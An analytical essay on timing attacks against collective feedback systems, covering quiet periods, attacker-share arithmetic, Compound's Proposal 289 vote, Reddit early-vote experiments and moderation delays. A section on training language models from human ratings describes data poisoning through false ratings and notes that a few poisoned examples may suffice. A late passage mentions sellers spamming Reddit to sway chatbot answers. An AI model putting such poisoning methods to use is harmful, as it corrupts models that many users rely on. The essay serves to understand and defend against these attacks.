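# Timing attacks on collective feedback systems when few honest participants are active

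## What a timing attack on collective feedback is, and when timing helps

A collective feedback system combines many people's votes, ratings, edits or reviews into one result. The result may be a film's average score, the order of posts on a front page, the current text of an encyclopedia article, a decision to spend a shared treasury, or training data for a language model. These systems rely on most contributors giving their own judgment, which limits the effect of the few who do not.

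But the total includes only the people who were active before the result became final, and their number rises and falls. In a timing attack, a small group exploits this by contributing when few other people do, or just before the result becomes final, and gains more influence than its size would normally give it.

"Timing attack" has a different meaning in cryptography, where the attacker measures how long a computer takes to run an encryption routine and works out the secret key from the running time. In a collective feedback system, the attacker only chooses when to vote or rate, and each vote or rating may look ordinary.

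### Honest participants and coordinated minorities

An honest participant gives their own judgment and is not acting for a coordinated group. Honest participants can still be careless, biased or wrong. A coordinated minority acts together and makes up less than half of the whole population. It can be a group of people or one person with many accounts, and the many-accounts version is known as a Sybil attack. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, consider coordinated attackers harder to detect than lone ones because members of a coalition can vary their behavior and partly hide among one another.

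The two groups are hard to tell apart in practice. The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where votes affect how visible a post is, forbids vote brigading, which means getting friends or colleagues to vote a post up or down together. A commenter on the forum's post *Please don't vote brigade* worried that people might stop voting on anything a friend had shown them, for fear of breaking the rule. Someone who follows a friend's link, reads the post and votes on its merits is still an honest participant. If such people stop voting, honest participation falls, and a coordinated group can sway the result more easily.

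### Four kinds of quiet period

A quiet period is a time when honest participation is well below its usual or eventual level. Quiet periods come in four kinds, which need somewhat different defenses.

The most familiar quiet period is the daily or weekly lull. In *Circadian patterns of Wikipedia editorial activity*, Yasseri, Sumi and Kertész (2011) sorted every edit in 34 language editions of Wikipedia by the hour. In most editions, activity is lowest at around 6 a.m., rises quickly until noon and then slowly until about 9 p.m. The depth of the trough depends largely on geography. It is deeper in the Italian and Hungarian editions, whose editors mostly live in one time zone, than in the English and Arabic editions, whose editors are spread across many. The weekly pattern varies more between editions. The English, German and Italian editions are busiest on working days, but editors of the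 Polish and Japanese editions do much of their work at weekends, so an attacker could not assume that Sunday is quiet everywhere.

People's use of AI systems follows a similar daily and weekly pattern. *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026) reports that students use the AI study assistant Syntea least between about 2 and 5 a.m., most at around 11 a.m., and less on Sunday than on any other day. These figures measure use, and we can only guess whether ratings follow the same pattern. Traffic also may not show how many people are present. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) describes an afternoon-to-evening peak in requests from Beijing to hosted AI models in late 2025, which may come from automated jobs run by a few heavy users.

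The kind of use also changes at weekends. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), personal conversations with the company's model Claude rise from about 35% of the total on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. A group that floods a weekend with ratings of business writing may therefore face even fewer honest raters than the overall traffic suggests.

None of this shows that attackers wait for quiet periods. Yasseri and colleagues cite an earlier study in which most offending edits by unregistered Wikipedia users were made during working hours and on working days. Most edits are made then, so the finding is weak evidence about what share of night edits were bad. It does suggest that ordinary vandals mostly edit during working hours, and that deliberate timing attacks are more specialized.

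The start-up period is the quiet time just after an item appears, before most honest participants have reached it. Every new post or product page has one, and an attacker who knows the publication time knows when it begins. Whole systems also have start-up periods. Nieto, Efron and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fully Fluctuating Sleepy Consensus from Minimal Assumptions* that Bitcoin, a digital currency whose records depend on computers run by "miners", grew from a handful of miners to many thousands.

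Participation can also drop because of an outage or a long decline. Nieto and colleagues list outages, government regulation and price crashes among the causes of past drops in Bitcoin mining. An outage usually ends, so the defenders can try to delay any decision until it does. Delaying may not help after a long decline, because the participants who left may not come back.

The last kind is the gap between a bad contribution and its correction. Many honest people may be online, but none has noticed the problem yet. Correction time is how long they take to notice and undo it. Sirur and Muller (2022), in *Properties of Reputation Lag Attack Strategies*, simulated an attacker who cheats people while news of the cheating is still spreading. Each of the 400 users trusted the attacker until the cheats they had heard of outnumbered the good deals by more than four. If news spread instantly, an attacker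 who only cheated could do so five times in total. With delayed news, the maximum is five cheats per user, or 2,000, and the fastest attackers came close to it. Attackers gained most from good deals by making them all first, waiting for news of them to spread, and then cheating.

Correction time is partly measurable on real platforms. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, large platforms report their moderation decisions to a public database. *Automated Transparency* (2024), a study of that database, defines "moderation delay" as the time between a user posting something and the platform moderating it, and finds such delays at platforms that detect illegal content manually, such as Pinterest. It is harder to tell whether correction slows down at weekends. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) shows a strong weekly cycle in LinkedIn's daily moderation actions, but fewer actions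 on a Sunday could simply mean that people posted less.

### The attacker share

The collection window is the stretch of time whose feedback the system pools for one decision or one training update. Suppose that *a* attacking contributions and *h* honest ones arrive in that window. The attacker share is then

attacker share = a / (a + h)

*a* and *h* are numbers of contributions, not people, so one person with fifty accounts can add fifty to *a*. Where some users' votes carry extra weight, as on the Effective Altruism Forum, *a* and *h* have to include the weights.

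An example with invented numbers shows how much the window matters. A site receives 800 honest ratings an hour during the 12 daytime hours and 200 an hour during the 12 nighttime hours. A coordinated group can submit 1,200 ratings in total.

| Collection window | Honest ratings | Attacking ratings | Attacker share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four hours by day | 3,200 | 1,200 | 27% |
| Four hours by night | 800 | 1,200 | 60% |
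| 24 hours | 12,000 | 1,200 | 9% |

In the 24-hour window, the attackers' share is 9% whenever their ratings arrive. In a four-hour window, two separate effects increase it. Concentrating all their ratings in a single window raises their share to 27% even during the day, three times their share over the whole day. Choosing a window during the lull raises it further, from 27% to 60%. The two effects are easy to confuse in a real incident because a sudden burst of votes at night involves both.

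The formula also gives the number of ratings an attack needs. To outnumber the honest raters, the group needs more than *h* ratings, which means over 3,200 in the daytime window, over 800 at night and over 12,000 across the full day. For any target share, the number needed is proportional to *h*, so on a night with a quarter of the usual honest ratings, the group needs only a quarter as many ratings of its own.

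The effect of a given share of attackers depends on how the system combines the ratings. Suppose every honest rater gives four stars and every attacker gives one. The average is 3.7 over 24 hours, but falls to 3.2 in the daytime window and 2.2 at night. The median, the middle rating when all are sorted, stays at four stars over the full 24 hours and in the daytime window. At night it drops to one because the attackers are the majority. A median therefore protects better than an average until the attackers' share reaches 50%, and gives no protection beyond that.

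The example assumes that the attackers can produce 1,200 ratings at any hour, while honest people sleep. Research on blockchains, the shared ledgers behind digital currencies, suggests that this assumption is often fair. In *Fully-Fluctuating Participation in Sleepy Consensus*, Efron, Neu and Pitassi (2025) study networks whose computers may be active or inactive at any moment. Bitcoin stays secure as long as honest miners hold most of the active computing power at every moment, which an honest majority in the whole population does not guarantee.

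Many newer blockchains give influence to people who hold the currency instead of people who run computations. Their usual security proofs require a stronger assumption, that honest participation at its lowest exceeds corrupt participation at its highest, even if the two occur far apart in time. They need this because a digital signature takes almost no computation to make, so corrupt participants can hand over their secret keys and go offline while one accomplice who stays online signs for all of them. Nieto and colleagues deal with a milder version, in which corrupt participants keep their keys but sign messages in advance. Their protocol checks who is online now by sending each participant a fresh random number to sign, which nobody could have signed beforehand.

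Ratings are more like signatures than like mining, because a group can prepare accounts for months and use them all in one quiet hour. It therefore makes sense to hold *a* fixed while *h* varies. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (Maric and Abbas, 2026) applies the same fraction to the devices active in a single round of federated learning, in which many devices train one model together.

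### Two conditions under which timing pays

Choosing a quiet period helps attackers only if a smaller *h* changes the outcome. The first condition is therefore that the outcome depends on the attackers' share of the feedback rather than on an absolute count. Averages and majority votes meet this condition. A rule that hides a post after 100 complaints does not, because 100 complaints have the same effect at noon as at 4 a.m. A minimum turnout can even make a quiet period worse for attackers. If the site in the example ignored any window with fewer than 3,000 ratings, the night attack would fail, since 1,200 attacking and 800 honest ratings make only 2,000. The daytime attack would still count, with the attackers' share at a weaker 27%.

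The second condition is that the result takes effect, or becomes hard to undo, before honest participants return. Suppose the group strikes in the first four hours of the night and the site keeps counting. The attacker share is 60% after four hours, 33% by morning and 9% by the following evening. The next day's honest ratings dilute the attack's effect on a running average, but they can't recover money the site paid out after the fourth hour. The attacker share therefore matters most at the cut-off, when the system fixes the result or someone copies it or acts on it. An attack just before the cut-off exploits the same weakness even without a lull, because it leaves honest people no time to respond.

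These conditions are a fairly crude model. They treat *h* as independent of what the attackers do, although a low early score may well discourage the people who would have corrected it. The conditions are still useful because real cases can contradict them. To test whether timing mattered in a given attack, one can keep the attackers' contributions as they were and substitute the honest participation of a busy period. If the attack would still have succeeded, timing was not the reason for its success, whatever hour it took place. The model itself would be in doubt if choosing a quiet period regularly helped attackers under fixed-count rules, or if it brought them lasting gains where honest people could easily reverse the result.

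### Training a language model on feedback

A language model produces text using its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train the model to predict text, and later often train it on human ratings, which people give by comparing two answers to the same question or clicking thumbs up or down. Developers commonly train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the language model's weights so that its answers score higher. The ratings therefore affect how the model answers people who never rated anything.

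Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The aim may be broad, such as making the model favor one product, or narrow, such as adding a hidden response to a particular phrase. An attacker can do this by submitting false ratings or by planting text where a developer will later collect it.

The share condition holds less clearly here than with a vote, because there is evidence that a fixed number of poisoned examples can be enough however large the training set is. If so, an attacker gains little by waiting until few honest participants are active. The reversal condition is easier to meet, because a developer cannot simply subtract a false rating from a model's weights the way a site can subtract a false vote from a tally. The usual remedy is to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model and retrain it without the bad data,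 which requires knowing which data were bad.

Continual learning means repeatedly updating a model's weights on new data after deployment. Each update is a cut-off with its own collection window. If a developer pools a year of ratings for one update, one quiet night has little effect on the total. If the developer updates the model every four hours, one night contains three complete windows.

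## Compound's Proposal 289: a treasury vote held over a weekend

Compound is a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, governs it. Members vote on proposals, and programs on the blockchain count the votes and automatically carry out whatever passes. On Sunday, July 28, 2024, a group led by an investor who goes by the name Humpy narrowly won a vote to move 499,000 of the DAO's tokens, worth about $24 million, into an investment vault the group controlled. Voting had opened late Thursday night. Michael Lewellen, a security adviser to Compound from the audit firm OpenZeppelin, suspected the group of choosing a weekend so that few opponents would vote.

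### Compound's voting rules

Each COMP token carries one vote at Compound, and anyone can buy COMP on an exchange. A token counts only after its owner delegates it, either to their own account or to someone else's.

Under the rules in Compound's documentation, an account with 25,000 delegated votes can submit a proposal. After a two-day review period, the program records how many votes each account has, and voting opens for three days. A proposal passes if it receives at least 400,000 votes in favor and more votes in favor than against. This minimum, the quorum, is 4% of the total supply of ten million tokens. A winning proposal waits two days in a program called a timelock before anyone can carry it out.

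Only votes in favor count toward the quorum. The quorum sets a minimum number of votes for an attack, but a group that holds 400,000 votes can meet it alone, however few other people vote.

The program records each holder's voting power before voting opens, so tokens bought or delegated after that don't count. Attackers and defenders must both have their tokens in place beforehand. The DAO adopted the two-day review in 2021 partly for this reason. *Governance Analysis Period* (2021), the proposal that introduced the review, describes it as giving holders time to move tokens or delegations before a vote begins.

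### Three attempts in three months

Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, traced the group's tokens on the blockchain. The 29 accounts behind the yes votes together held 853 COMP in late March 2024 and had gathered 682,181 by late July. Most came through four exchanges, and Humpy borrowed another 118,089 from Compound.

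The group first tried on May 6, asking for 92,000 COMP. Haig reports in *Compound Community Accuses Notorious Whale Of Engineering Governance Attack* that Lewellen warned the next day that the proposer and five newly funded wallets controlled 325,333 votes, 81% of the quorum. The proposal received 710,978 votes against and 95,865 in favor, and Humpy withdrew it. A second attempt on July 15 lost by 578,664 to 118,530.

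In both votes the group used far fewer votes than it controlled. In *Anatomy and antidote for Compound War*, alextnetto.eth, guiriba.eth and colleagues suspect that the second attempt was bait to find out how many votes the DAO could raise in its defense. They are guessing at the motive, but the group did return with about 100,000 more votes than the July opposition.

The third attempt, Proposal 289, asked for 499,000 COMP. Its text described this as 5% of the treasury's idle tokens, the same percentage the group had given for 92,000 COMP. Bankless' *Compound Reels as Whale Voter Dominates DAO* put the amount at a quarter of the treasury. Until the last 34 minutes of voting, the proposal had about 118,600 votes in favor, almost the same number as the second attempt had received. Then 563,591 more arrived, the last eight minutes before voting closed. The final count was 682,191 in favor and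 633,636 against.

Humpy denied that this was theft. The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024) quotes a reply in which Humpy called "steal funds" a "wrongful & misleading phrase" and said that the contract holding the tokens allowed only a fixed set of actions. Compound's voters would have to approve each phase, including any withdrawal. The group also had a stake in Compound's success. At that day's price, its votes represented about $33 million of COMP, more than it was asking for, although some of that COMP was borrowed.

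During the second attempt, the trading firm Wintermute had already objected that a vote to withdraw would achieve nothing, because only the Golden Boys, as Humpy's group called itself, could then carry out the withdrawal. The payment would also have given the group the tokens' voting power. alextnetto.eth and colleagues estimated that the group would then have controlled about 1.1 million votes, and no Compound proposal had drawn a million since December 2022. The DAO might therefore have been unable to outvote the group afterward, even with all its voters back after the weekend.

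### Did the weekend decide it?

Protos' *Compound DAO asleep at the wheel as $25M governance 'attack' passes* quotes Lewellen's suspicion that the group had arranged for "the majority of the voting period" to fall on a weekend. Most of the period did fall on a weekend. Compound's program measures time in blocks, the batches of transactions that Ethereum now adds every 12 seconds. Its nominal three-day voting period is 19,710 blocks, or about 66 hours. The Block reports that voting opened at 11:40 p.m. on Thursday. If that is US Eastern time, about 41 of the 66 hours fell on Saturday and Sunday.

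*Understanding Blockchain Governance* (Messias, Pahari and colleagues, 2023) studied Compound's 133 proposals up to November 2022 and found that the median vote came about 32 hours after voting opened. For Proposal 289, that would have been Saturday morning, which makes the choice of days look worse for the defenders.

The turnout is less suspicious, since the two sides together cast 1,315,827 votes, 13% of the total supply and the most in a year and a half. ForkLog's *Compound Community Suspects Governance Attack* counted 57 voting addresses, against a median of 38 in Messias and colleagues' data. But the group cast slightly more than half of the votes, so the opposition's turnout needs a separate comparison. The table compares the group's 682,191 votes with the votes its opponents cast on other occasions in 2024.

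| Vote | Votes cast against the group's side | Result against 682,191 votes |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt, May | 710,978 | Group loses by 28,787 |
| Second attempt, July | 578,664 | Group wins by 103,527 |
| Proposal 289, July 25–28 | 633,636 | Group wins by 48,555 |
| New veto role, August | 1,398,783 | Group loses by 716,592 |

The second attempt is the most useful comparison because it came only days earlier. Haig dates the start of voting to July 17, while Tally's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024) gives July 21 to 23, but on either account most of the voting took place on working days. Opponents cast about 55,000 fewer votes in that attempt than they did over the weekend, so the group's 682,191 votes would have won it by a wider margin. Pahari and colleagues write that opposition shrank with each proposal, but their counts show that it rose again for the third.

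Proposal 289 would have failed if it had faced as much opposition as in May. The margin on July 28 was also so thin that the weekend could have changed the result by reducing the opponents' votes by about 7%. An effect of that size is plausible, but three proposal votes are too few to detect it or rule it out.

The bought and borrowed tokens mattered more than the weekend timing. Without them, the group would have had fewer than a thousand votes and would have lost on any day of the week. CoinDesk's *Mark Zuckerberg Could Teach DAOs Like Compound a Governance Lesson* (November 2024) reported that OpenZeppelin, Lewellen's own firm, attributed the problem to the "one token, one vote" system itself.

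Abstentions also mattered, and most had nothing to do with the weekend. In November 2022, three investment firms, Polychain Capital, Bain Capital Ventures and a16z, together held 909,796 delegated votes, by Messias and colleagues' count. If they still held those votes in July 2024, at least one of the three cannot have voted against Proposal 289, because fewer votes than that were cast against it. Any one of them could have reversed the result. Other large holders, including exchanges, had never delegated their tokens at all. alextnetto.eth and colleagues attribute this to legal compliance, the security of stored tokens, and apathy, all of which would have applied on a weekday too.

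The evidence that timing mattered is stronger for the last half hour than for the weekend. The running count was public, and until then it pointed to a third easy defeat for the group. Each vote costs a transaction fee, which averaged $7.88 in Messias and colleagues' data, so delegates had a small reason not to vote when they seemed to be winning. If the group had cast all its votes on Friday, its opponents would have had two days to find another 50,000 votes.

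The August vote suggests that those votes existed. The DAO voted 1,398,783 to none to create a role with the power to veto proposals, and Pahari and colleagues note that none of the group's accounts took part. Even if that total includes all 300,000 votes that the DAO lent from its treasury to selected delegates that month, about 1.1 million remain. People are more likely to vote after seeing an attack succeed, so turnout in August was probably higher than a public warning in July would have produced.

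### What the two-day delay allowed

The payment could not go out until Proposal 289 had spent 48 hours in the timelock. About an hour after the result, a delegate submitted Proposal 290, which would have transferred control of the timelock to a wallet run jointly by trusted members. The program would record voting power for Proposal 290 about 44 hours after its submission, roughly three hours before the payment could go out. If the defenders had waited until Monday morning, the group could have voted on Proposal 290 with the treasury's own tokens.

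Proposal 290 needed about a week to take effect, so it could not stop the payment. As long as Humpy kept at least 25,000 votes, only Humpy could cancel Proposal 289, so the DAO had to negotiate. On July 29 Bryan Colligan, Compound's head of business development, offered a new program that would pay 30% of Compound's current and future reserves to people who lock up their COMP. Haig reports in *Compound Agrees To Distribute 30% Of Reserves To COMP Stakers* that the offer expired that night. If Humpy refused, Compound would go ahead with Proposal 290 and strip the group's delegate of voting power. Humpy accepted, both proposals were dropped, and the 499,000 COMP stayed in the treasury.

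The delay worked, but the defenders had to use it to make a threat and an offer because no one had the authority to reject the proposal. They therefore voted for a veto role two weeks later.

### Evidence from local elections

The effect of timing on turnout is easier to study in American local elections than in Proposal 289, which can't be rerun on a weekday. Many cities and school districts vote on a different date from national elections, and some have switched to the national date. Hajnal, Kogan and Markarian (2022), in *Who Votes*, report that this switch generally doubles turnout.

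Sarah Anzia argued in *Election Timing and the Electoral Influence of Interest Groups* (2011) that low turnout helps organized groups, whose members vote regardless of the date. In school board elections, the strongest such group is usually the teachers' union. Anzia found that districts paid experienced teachers over 3% more if they held school board elections on a different day from national elections rather than on the same day.

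This comparison alone doesn't show whether the date caused the higher pay, because strong unions might both win better salaries and keep elections on quiet dates. Anzia's *The Election Timing Effect* (2012) therefore used a 2006 Texas law that forced about a fifth of the state's school districts to move their elections to the national date. After the switch, teachers in those districts received smaller raises than they otherwise would have.

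Later work suggests the effect on results can be small. *Election Timing, Electorate Composition, and Policy Outcomes* (Kogan, Lavertu and Peskowitz, 2018) combined more than 10,000 school tax referendums with data on who voted in them. Interest groups made up more of the electorate at quiet dates, but probably not by enough to affect outcomes much. Age changed the most, with older people the most overrepresented.

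An advantage of a few percent would have been enough to decide the Compound vote, where the margin was under four percentage points. But the parallel with local elections is loose, because a teachers' union cannot buy half a million extra votes on an exchange, and local turnout depends on the habits of thousands of people. At Compound, half of the proposals that passed up to 2022 needed the votes of only two large delegates, so a weekend vote could depend on whether one particular delegate was available.

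### Other DAOs and later rule changes

Compound had faced a similar threat in 2022, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun allegedly borrowed COMP to submit and vote for a proposal, which failed. *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) lists 28 incidents across many organizations, and Pahari and colleagues classify ten of these as attacks by people who acquired enough tokens to win a vote. Five of the ten failed, each time because a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. At Yuan Finance, the attack succeeded because the person who held a veto did not use it.

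Synthetify, which lost its treasury in 2023, may be a purer case of absent members. A user acquired enough votes to pass a proposal that sent the treasury's funds to that user. If members have stopped reading proposals altogether, an attacker doesn't need to wait for a weekend, and a longer voting period doesn't help.

Only four of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues examined had any protection against last-minute votes. On the final day, Lido accepts only votes against a proposal. Angle, Origin and Frax extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late. Seven of the 48, including the large exchange Uniswap, had all three weaknesses that the researchers identified at Compound: votes for sale, no protection against late voting, and no veto.

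In early 2025, Compound adopted ScopeLift's *Compound Governor Contracts Upgrade* (2025), which added a rule that extends voting when a proposal reaches its quorum late. The rule would have kept voting on Proposal 289 open into the working week, because the proposal was far below the 400,000-vote quorum until the last 34 minutes. It does not extend voting if the lead changes late but the quorum was reached early. A group can therefore still reach the quorum early and hold back the votes that decide the result, although reaching the quorum early warns its opponents.

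In August 2024, the DAO also tried to raise ordinary participation by lending 300,000 votes to selected delegates. Critics objected that these delegates had gained power without risking their own money. According to DL News' *Compound DAO rejects proposal to recall $13m voting power from special delegates* (2025), Humpy backed a proposal to take the votes back, but almost 70% of the votes cast went against it. Some of the delegates holding the borrowed votes voted to keep them. One delegate defended the program as a "bulwark against DAO capture", and the loan is about six times the margin by which Proposal 289 passed.

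## Reddit: the first votes on a new post

The first votes on a Reddit post have the most influence, whereas at Compound the last votes decided the result. Reddit users post links and text in thousands of topic communities, called subreddits, and vote on each other's posts. Each subreddit shows its posts in a ranked list. A post's score is its up-votes minus its down-votes, and a new post starts with one point, its author's own vote. Readers mostly see the posts near the top, so a post's early ranking affects who will ever vote on it.

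### What one early vote is worth

Reddit's "hot" ranking combines a post's score with the time of posting. Miller, in *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, gives the rule for a post with a positive score, which amounts to

ranking value = log₁₀(up-votes − down-votes) + (time of posting, in seconds) / 45,000

The formula counts time from a fixed date in 2005, so newer posts start higher. The logarithm rises by one each time the score multiplies by ten, and the time term rises by one every 45,000 seconds, or 12.5 hours. Going from 1 point to 10 therefore lifts a post as much as posting it 12.5 hours later would, and so does going from 100 to 1,000. The table applies the formula to a single extra up-vote.

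| Score before the vote | Score after | Same effect as posting later by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 hours 46 minutes |
| 10 | 11 | 31 minutes |
| 100 | 101 | 3 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 20 seconds |

Four friends who upvote a new post raise it in the ranking as much as if it had been posted almost nine hours later, but if they wait until it has 1,000 points, their votes are equivalent to just over a minute.

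A post's age soon matters more to its rank than its votes. Olson (2014), in *The window of virality on Reddit*, observed that most posts on the front page were less than 12 hours old. Under the ranking formula, a post with 3,000 points ranks above one with 4,000 if it is just over an hour and a half newer. A good post that nobody notices in its first half day has little chance of reaching the front page later.

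Early down-votes could do even more damage in an older version of Reddit's code, which the programming site Coderwall reproduces. A post with a score of zero got no credit for being new, so one down-vote could put a new post below every post with a positive score until someone browsing the newest posts voted it up again. The version Miller gives does not have this flaw. Reddit has changed its ranking since then, and its feeds probably also depend on how fast comments arrive, so these figures may not hold for the site today.

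The logarithm keeps a popular post's later votes from counting for far too much. Lemmy, an open-source alternative to Reddit, also uses one because votes tend to snowball, as its developers explain in *Trending / Hot / Best Sorting algorithm* (2019). But the logarithm also makes each vote count most when a post has the fewest votes.

### One random vote on 93,019 posts

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, tested how a single vote on the live site affects a post's final score. Between September 2013 and January 2014, their program picked the newest post on Reddit every two minutes and randomly gave it one up-vote, one down-vote or no vote. It voted immediately or after a delay of up to an hour, and recorded the post's score four days later. About 31,000 posts fell into each group. Because the choice was random, the posts in the three groups should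 have been equally good on average, and any difference in their scores should come from that one vote.

After the researchers subtracted their own votes, up-voted posts finished 11.02% higher than untouched posts on average, and down-voted posts finished 5.15% lower. An up-vote also made a post 7.9% more likely to reach 1,000 points and 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000. These increases are relative, so if 100 untouched posts reached 2,000 points, about 125 posts in an equally large up-voted group would. A down-vote made no difference to a post's chance of scoring that high.

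Few posts reach 2,000 points, so the 24.6% figure is less certain than the average effect. It is also the source of a stronger claim in a university press release, *Your (social media) votes matter* (Sieff, 2017), which quotes Weninger as saying up-voted posts were 24% more likely to reach the front page. The experiment did not measure that, because each user sees a different front page. For most posts the extra vote changed little. At least half ended with two points or fewer, and the gains came mainly from posts that would have done fairly well anyway.

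The researchers expected immediate votes to have the largest effect, but an up-vote on a post worked almost as well an hour later. The formula may explain this, because a vote's effect depends on the score the post already has, and after an hour many posts still have only one or two points. The start-up period may therefore last much longer than a few minutes for a post nobody has noticed. The experiment tested delays of up to an hour, so it doesn't show how much an up-vote matters after half a day.

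If a vote has more effect when few people participate, the effect should be larger in quiet subreddits. Glenski and Weninger found almost no relationship between the number of posts a subreddit received and whether the effect there was statistically significant. But this is a weak test, because busy subreddits contributed more posts to the experiment, which made small effects easier to detect there. The published results compare delays and subreddits but not hours of the day, so they don't show whether a vote at 4 a.m. has more effect than one at noon.

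### Ranking and herding

An early up-vote can raise a post's final score through ranking or herding. In ranking, the vote moves the post up the list, so more people see it and some of them vote for it, which moves it up again. This works on Reddit because the great majority of votes there are up-votes. In herding, people see a high score and become more inclined to vote the same way. Glenski and Weninger attribute most of the effect on posts to ranking, but their experiment could not separate the two because the vote they added changed both a post's position and its visible score.

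*Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) gives better evidence of herding. The experiment also added random votes, but to comments on a site that sorted them by age, so a vote could change the score readers saw without moving the comment. According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, and the researchers could not name the site for legal reasons.

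One up-vote raised a comment's final score by 25%. Down-votes had no clear lasting effect. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some readers corrected the low score while others lowered it further, and the two reactions canceled out. The researchers found little sign that the false votes had merely attracted a different kind of voter. The same groups of users voted differently after seeing a different score.

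Glenski and Weninger ran a second experiment on Reddit comments, which makes a closer comparison possible.

| | Muchnik and colleagues: comments | Glenski and Weninger: posts | Glenski and Weninger: comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 101,281 | 93,019 | 96,486 |
| Votes change the order? | No | Yes | Yes, among replies to the same post or comment |
| Average effect of one up-vote | +25% | +11% | No significant change |
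| Average effect of one down-vote | No significant change | −5% | −37% |

Both studies found that one arbitrary vote can change how hundreds of strangers later vote and that up-votes can snowball, but their findings on down-votes differ. Ranking is a plausible explanation. Reddit shows only the top 200 comments by default, so in a long thread one down-vote may hide a new comment from the readers who would have corrected its score. On the other site, the comment stayed where it was, and some readers did correct the score.

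It is harder to explain why up-votes had no effect on Reddit comments. If people generally copy the scores they see, these comments should have gained too. Glenski and Weninger picked comments on a post that was already rising, so many may have been visible without the extra up-votes, but they could not check this because they did not record each comment's position. I am therefore more confident in ranking than in herding as an explanation for votes on Reddit, since the good evidence for herding comes from one unnamed site.

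### Defenses against each mechanism

Hiding a new post's score can reduce herding. Glenski and Weninger describe a comparison by Wu and Huberman of two sites, one of which hid earlier ratings until a person had voted. Ratings on that site followed regular patterns, while opinions on the site that showed earlier ratings ended up either neutral or polarized. Early votes still affect a post's ranking, though, if the site sorts by the hidden score.

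A site can weaken the ranking effect by showing new posts in random order, or by giving each one a minimum number of views before votes affect its position. Glenski and Weninger cite an experiment by Lerman and Hogg in which random order produced the least biased ratings. Sorting by popularity made the results inconsistent, because small early differences grew. But random order shows people many dull posts, so they may stop reading.

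Other defenses act on the false votes, and so help against both mechanisms. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, lets people vote only after they have earned enough reputation points. *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) reports that users objected when the company proposed dropping this requirement, because they considered it essential for quality. A threshold makes new accounts useless for voting, but it also excludes honest newcomers. Losing them matters on a site where few people vote, because every honest vote lost increases the attacker's share.

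Vote brigading by a large group leaves a conspicuous burst of votes. At the time of the experiment, Reddit encouraged links between subreddits that let visitors read but not vote, which kept fans of one baseball team from voting down a rival team's posts. Glenski and Weninger call the smaller version, in which someone asks a few friends for early up-votes, "vote nudging". A site can easily catch one person voting from several accounts at the same internet address, but a few friends voting from home on their own accounts look much more like ordinary readers.

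Reddit also cancels votes from accounts it considers fake, nearly two million a day according to PPC Land's *Reddit at 21*. Speed matters because canceling a false vote later does not remove the honest votes it attracted. The 11% gain in the experiment excludes the researchers' own vote. Reddit now tries to act earlier, and according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*, it uses language models to look for suspicious activity from the moment someone creates an account.

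A new site has few honest voters anywhere, which makes all these defenses harder. Digg, an older competitor of Reddit, relaunched and then cut most of its staff in March 2026. According to 9to5Mac, its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, said the company noticed spammers within hours of opening its test version. Reuters reports that automated accounts undermined Digg's voting and that the company failed to win enough users from established competitors. These two problems probably made each other worse.

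Companies now have a reason to manipulate Reddit beyond reaching its readers. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, describes how peptide sellers spammed a biohacking subreddit to influence chatbots' answers.

### Moderation by hour of the day

Besides votes, Reddit's defenses include moderators, who can remove a post however high it ranks. But *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work* (2022) found that the most active 10% of the Reddit moderators it studied did 68% of the daily work, so moderation could slow down considerably when a few of the most active ones are asleep.

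Some evidence suggests that the speed of deletion varies over the day. *The Velocity of Censorship* (2013) tracked deletions on Weibo, a Chinese social network, in the summer of 2012. Censors deleted posts even late at night, but the posts they deleted in the morning had been up for longer. They seemed to be working through the night's backlog while new posts arrived, and they caught up by late morning or early afternoon.

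The closest measurement for a site run by volunteers comes from Charcoal, a group whose program SmokeDetector finds spam on Stack Exchange. In a draft report from 2017, the group wrote that most spam on Stack Overflow arrived between 04:00 and 12:00 UTC, which is night in the Americas and daytime in much of Asia. Users took just over five minutes on average to get a reported post removed, and longer during those eight hours. Charcoal then let its software cast one of the flags needed to delete a post, and removal during the spam peak became slightly faster than average. With three automatic flags, the average fell to between one and two minutes.

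The pattern is equally consistent with spammers waiting for American moderators to go to bed and with spammers working ordinary office hours in Asia. Removal may also have been slower just because there was more spam. Nobody appears to have published a good measurement of attacks timed to moderators' sleeping hours, on Reddit or elsewhere.

### The 2023 moderator protests

In June 2023, moderators on Reddit and Stack Exchange stopped work in protest, which might have shown what happens when a site loses many of its defenders at once. Reddit's moderators were protesting new limits on access to the site's data and on outside moderation tools. *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025) reports that almost 7,000 subreddits went private on June 12, with further closures through the month. Going private shut out most attackers as well as most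 readers, so the protest did not simply leave the usual targets unguarded. No study seems to have measured vote manipulation in the subreddits that stayed open.

The Stack Exchange strike began on June 5, after the company restricted moderators from removing AI-generated answers. Wu and colleagues write that spam and unfinished moderation work quickly piled up, especially on large sites. In IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023), a striking moderator said that spam often stayed up for half an hour or more. That is many times the average in Charcoal's report, but the moderator was describing bad cases and had reason to show that the strike was working.

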